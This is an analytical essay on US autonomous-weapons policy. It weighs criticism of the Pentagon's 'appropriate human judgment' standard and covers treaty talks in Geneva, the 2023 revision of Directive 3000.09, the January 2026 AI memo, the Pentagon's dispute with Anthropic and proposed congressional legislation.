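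After leaving office, Esper joined Red Cell Partners, which builds and funds defense and health care start-ups. Semafor observed that the job gave him obvious reasons to want more military work for AI firms. His later remarks therefore warrant some caution, though he had made the same case as defense secretary.

Esper had presented a company's right to refuse the military as something that set America apart from its rivals. After the AI company Anthropic refused to let the military use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, Trump ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using its products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar defense contractors from working with it.

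## What did critics object to, and how far were they answered?

Few critics objected to Esper's own statements. Klare came close to doing so when he contrasted Esper's call to speed up AI adoption with how little the Pentagon had done to apply its new ethical principles. Most objections concern those principles, which Esper adopted, or the wider US policy, which he inherited and upheld. Some were made before he became secretary of defense and others years after he left, so they were not replies to him.

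Critics argued that "appropriate" judgment was too vague to constrain anyone, that the United States was wrong to oppose a treaty, and that the Pentagon could waive or rewrite its own rules.

### Is "appropriate" too vague?

The best-known reaction to the Pentagon's AI principles came from Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare. In the Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020), she worried that they were "a bit of an ethics-washing project" and said the word "appropriate" was "open to a lot of interpretations". The technology site The Next Web, in *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020), objected that the principles placed no restrictions on how the military could use AI. It dismissed the promise to be able to deactivate misbehaving systems as little more than "adding an off switch".

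The Associated Press also repeated the misconception that the 2012 directive "requires humans to be in control of automated weapons", which made the new principles look looser than the directive.

To illustrate Suchman's complaint, suppose a commander sends twenty drones over a valley with orders to destroy any truck carrying a rocket launcher, and nobody sees the trucks before the drones strike. The principles don't specify whether this is an appropriate level of judgment. One officer could say it is, because the commander chose the valley, the hour and the type of target, while another could say it is inadequate, because farmers use the same road.

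The Pentagon replied that it wanted broad wording. Jack Shanahan, the general who ran its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argued that specific restrictions could become outdated and hamper the military. "Tech adapts. Tech evolves," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military adopts new ethics principles for using AI in war*, a longer version of the same report. The government had defended the directive's wording in much the same way in its 2018 white paper.

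Open-ended standards can work. Courts apply "reasonable care" to situations nobody foresaw, and each ruling makes the phrase a little more definite. But the Pentagon interprets "appropriate" for itself, largely in private. In 2023 a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore have no decided cases to show them what the word means, and Shanahan's argument about changing technology does not justify their absence.

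Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, was more favorable, calling the principles a good first step. She hoped they would encourage international norms, since other countries might take AI ethics more seriously if the United States did. But she said the military still had to show that it could critically evaluate the huge data sets its AI systems use, and their cybersecurity risks.

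Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, was also fairly positive. He thought the principles "could go a long way" toward reducing the risks if the Pentagon fully implemented them, which meant training the people involved and making contractors comply. Shanahan himself called writing the principles "the easy part". Klare noted that only the "governable" principle dealt with a weapon that acts in unintended and possibly lethal ways.

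The Pentagon has been slow to put responsible AI into practice. In 2022 it published a plan of 64 tasks for doing so. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 29 unfinished in April 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). The division that supports the work had filled three of its ten posts. The auditors also found that the Pentagon counted finished tasks but did not measure whether it was implementing responsible AI. Crootof had asked for evidence that the military could do this well, and after six years there is little.

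The Pentagon's testing rules are its more concrete response to the charge of vagueness. Testing can show how often a drone mistakes a farm truck for a rocket launcher, but it can't determine how much of the decision a person should make, which was Suchman's question.

Human Rights Watch objected in a 2023 review that the reissued directive calls only for "sufficient confidence" in a weapon's robustness, where the 2012 text sought to "ensure" it. The new wording is arguably more realistic, since no test program can guarantee how a weapon will behave in a war. A shortage of testers would matter more than the change in wording. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the latest Pentagon budget request would cut the office in charge of operational testing by two-thirds.

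The demand for a clearer standard also comes from inside the Army. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) argues that Pentagon policy covers the development of autonomous weapons in detail but gives commanders too little guidance on when, where and how to use them. Deveraux wants the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgment, and proposes that a trained staff exercises it before launch by properly planning a lawful attack. By that definition, the commander in the valley example could well have met the standard. Critics of the word "appropriate" do not always consider that a precise standard can permit more than a vague one.

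A precise rule can also be too crude. To prevent rubber-stamping, Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defense and waivers for commanders. It would be easy to check whether five seconds had passed, but that may be plenty of time for a lone tank in a desert and far too little for a truck in a village. Differences like this are the basis of the Pentagon's case for flexibility.

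### Why did the United States oppose a treaty?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. The convention's members, which Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) counted as 125 states, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

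At the August 2019 meeting, a few weeks after Esper became secretary of defense, the United States and Russia opposed negotiating a treaty and called the idea "premature". In early 2019, Human Rights Watch's *Deadly US Applications of Artificial Intelligence* had already described the United States as "steadfast in its refusal" to consider a treaty.

The states did agree on 11 guiding principles, ten in 2018 and the last in 2019. Under the first ten, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states should check whether new weapons are lawful. Under the last, humans and machines can interact in various ways, but their interaction should ensure that any use of the weapon is lawful. The principles are not binding, and Human Rights Watch considered them an inadequate response, pointing out that states had meant them only to guide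 their own discussions.

The United States was content to build on the principles because it believed existing law was enough. On that view, an army already breaks the law of war if it uses a drone that can't tell civilians from combatants. If a drone can tell them apart better than a soldier can, a ban would take away the safer weapon. Australia made a similar argument about avoiding civilian casualties, and Esper's comparison with a 19-year-old infantryman in 2026 relies on the same idea.

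That is a good reply to the objection that the machines make mistakes, but a weaker one to the argument about accountability. The law places its duties on people, and a commander can only carry them out by predicting what the weapon will do. If software behaves in a way that neither its makers nor its users could foresee, it may be hard to hold any of them responsible for the deaths it causes. The United States answers that commanders must take precautions and that testing should establish the weapon's reliability, but a weapon can pass its tests and still fail in an unfamiliar place.

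The reply does not address the moral objection. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called weapons that can target and attack people by themselves "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable". People who agree with him will object even if the machine is more accurate than a soldier. Data on accuracy will therefore not settle their disagreement with people who care only about how many civilians die and see no reason to ban the more accurate weapon.

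It is also odd for a government that thinks existing law is sufficient to call a treaty "premature," since the word implies that one might be needed later, when the technology is better understood. But by then militaries may have bought the weapons and planned around them, and would be more reluctant to give them up. Campaigners cite the convention's ban on blinding lasers as proof that states can act early.

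The United States was less isolated in 2020 than campaigners sometimes suggested. Of the 97 countries that had stated a position on autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch counted 30 that wanted a ban. These included China, which proposed banning their use but not their development or production. Several other countries endorsed human control without supporting a treaty. The Czech Republic, for example, said that the decision to end a life "must remain under meaningful human control" but did not back proposals for new law.

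Support for a treaty grew after Esper left office. By 2023, more than 70 countries considered one necessary and achievable, according to Human Rights Watch. Most proposals would ban some weapons, such as those that operate without meaningful human control, and regulate the rest. The United States had proposed a voluntary code of conduct in 2021, but the proposal won little support.

In March 2026 governments met in Geneva to discuss a draft treaty, and Human Rights Watch urged them to strengthen it. The negotiating group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November. No treaty on autonomous weapons can be in force in December 2026, whatever that conference decided, because a new protocol takes effect only six months after 20 states consent to it.

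Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, as they did for the bans on antipersonnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would avoid the consensus rule, but the resulting treaty would not bind the United States, which never joined the earlier two, or any other military power that stayed away.

### Can the Pentagon drop its own rules?

The directive is department policy, and Congress does not have to approve changes to it. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reported fears that the Pentagon could override the "already meek" directive or replace it with something much weaker.

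When the Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, an official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing program, called the new version "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch broadly agreed, and its main complaint was that so little had changed. The new text kept the waiver for urgent military need, banned no weapon outright and did not specify who decides what level of judgment is appropriate. It also applied only to the Pentagon and not to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

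Some of the changes made the rules stricter. Designers already had to keep a weapon's attacks within the time frame its operators intended, and now had to keep them within the intended area too. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms or targets could also require a new review.

Human Rights Watch was more worried by a change to the definition of "unintended engagement". The 2012 text covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack, while the 2023 text covers force "against" them. If a drone hits the right rocket launcher but also destroys a water main, the damage to the main seems to fall under the old definition but not the new one. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change was meant to broaden the definition, which is hard to reconcile with the wording. The change shows that the Pentagon can alter what its safeguards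 cover by editing a glossary, although the law of war still limits this kind of harm.

The Pentagon also deleted some references to "control". The official said the word had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment".

Secrecy makes the waiver hard to assess. No weapon had gone through senior review by 2019, but Breaking Defense pointed out that this could mean every weapon that qualified for review had received a waiver. Congress has since included a provision on autonomous weapons waivers in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, and the Institute for Law & AI lists it among the act's notable parts.

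### Did the January 2026 memo remove the requirement?

The most serious recent charge is that the Pentagon has already dropped its requirement for human judgment. The charge is based on Human Rights Watch's statement in March 2026 that the January memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement.

The unclassified text of the memo does not support this. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the memo on 9 January, and the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, published it as its AI strategy. Hegseth does not mention Directive 3000.09, autonomous weapon reviews or human judgment in that text. He had the authority to cancel the directive but did not, and leaving a rule out of a strategy does not repeal it. The memo also has a classified annex, but Hegseth describes it as a list of special initiatives, so it is unlikely to repeal a public directive.

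Human Rights Watch had better grounds for its concern about where the policy was heading. Hegseth wrote in his memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He named testing and certification among the areas in which officials must eliminate "blockers", and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. No statute requires the senior review of autonomous weapons. Hegseth neither said that the board could waive this review nor ruled it out, but the directive allows only the deputy secretary to waive it.

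Hegseth also ordered his AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo. Its section on "responsible AI" is about keeping ideology out of AI models and avoiding suppliers' limits on lawful military use. It does not mention the five principles Esper adopted.

Later documents treat the directive as still in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. That month a Pentagon official cited the directive as current policy in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The 2023 text, including the phrase about human judgment, therefore seems to be in force in December 2026.

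The same Pentagon official repeated the old misconception, telling NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". This is true only in Deveraux's sense, which also covers the twenty drones in the valley. In that sense, people are always in the loop because they design the weapon, give it a mission and decide where to send it.

Trump's memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that respect the chain of command and that people can monitor and correct, but it does not specify what the new directive should require of operators. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. Yearly reviews could keep the safeguards up to date, but they also give each administration a regular chance to loosen them.

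### The dispute with Anthropic

The dispute with Anthropic, which began over a contract, shows how the Pentagon treats a limit stricter than its own. The company had ruled out using its AI model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but said that current AI was not reliable enough to power them. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any such model in an autonomous weapon, so the two sides were arguing about possible future uses.

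Hegseth's January memo had ordered that new AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Soon after Hegseth moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, its competitor OpenAI agreed to those terms. Human Rights Watch took the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

That goes a little too far, because the directive has allowed fully autonomous weapons, subject to review, since 2012. The Pentagon could therefore reject Anthropic's limit without breaking its own rule. The dispute does show that the Pentagon was unwilling to let a supplier hold it to a stricter one. A contract that promises only "any lawful use" would also give the supplier no grounds to object if the Pentagon weakened the directive, because the directive is policy, not law.

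Courts have disagreed about the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, which is a separate matter from how much human judgment a weapon needs.

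### Could Congress make the standard binding?

Congress could answer the third objection by writing the standard into law, and on 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would do so. Liang reports that the bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", write the directive's review process into law and create a database of failures and near misses. Operators would have to be able to intervene or shut weapons down, and weapons would have to record how they selected targets. The bill would also forbid using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

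Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS he was not very worried about the coming rewrite because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should protect the human role in decisions to use force. Senator Ruben Gallego was more worried and argued that taking people out of those decisions would make it easier to go to war.

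The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and in the summer of 2026 Liang was uncertain whether the Senate text would reach final passage. If the Senate text did pass, the Pentagon could no longer drop the standard on its own. But NOTUS points out that the bill does not define appropriate human judgment. The records and shutdown controls would make it easier to find out what the drones in the valley had done, and perhaps to stop them in time, but whether the commander should have sent them would still depend on the meaning of "appropriate".
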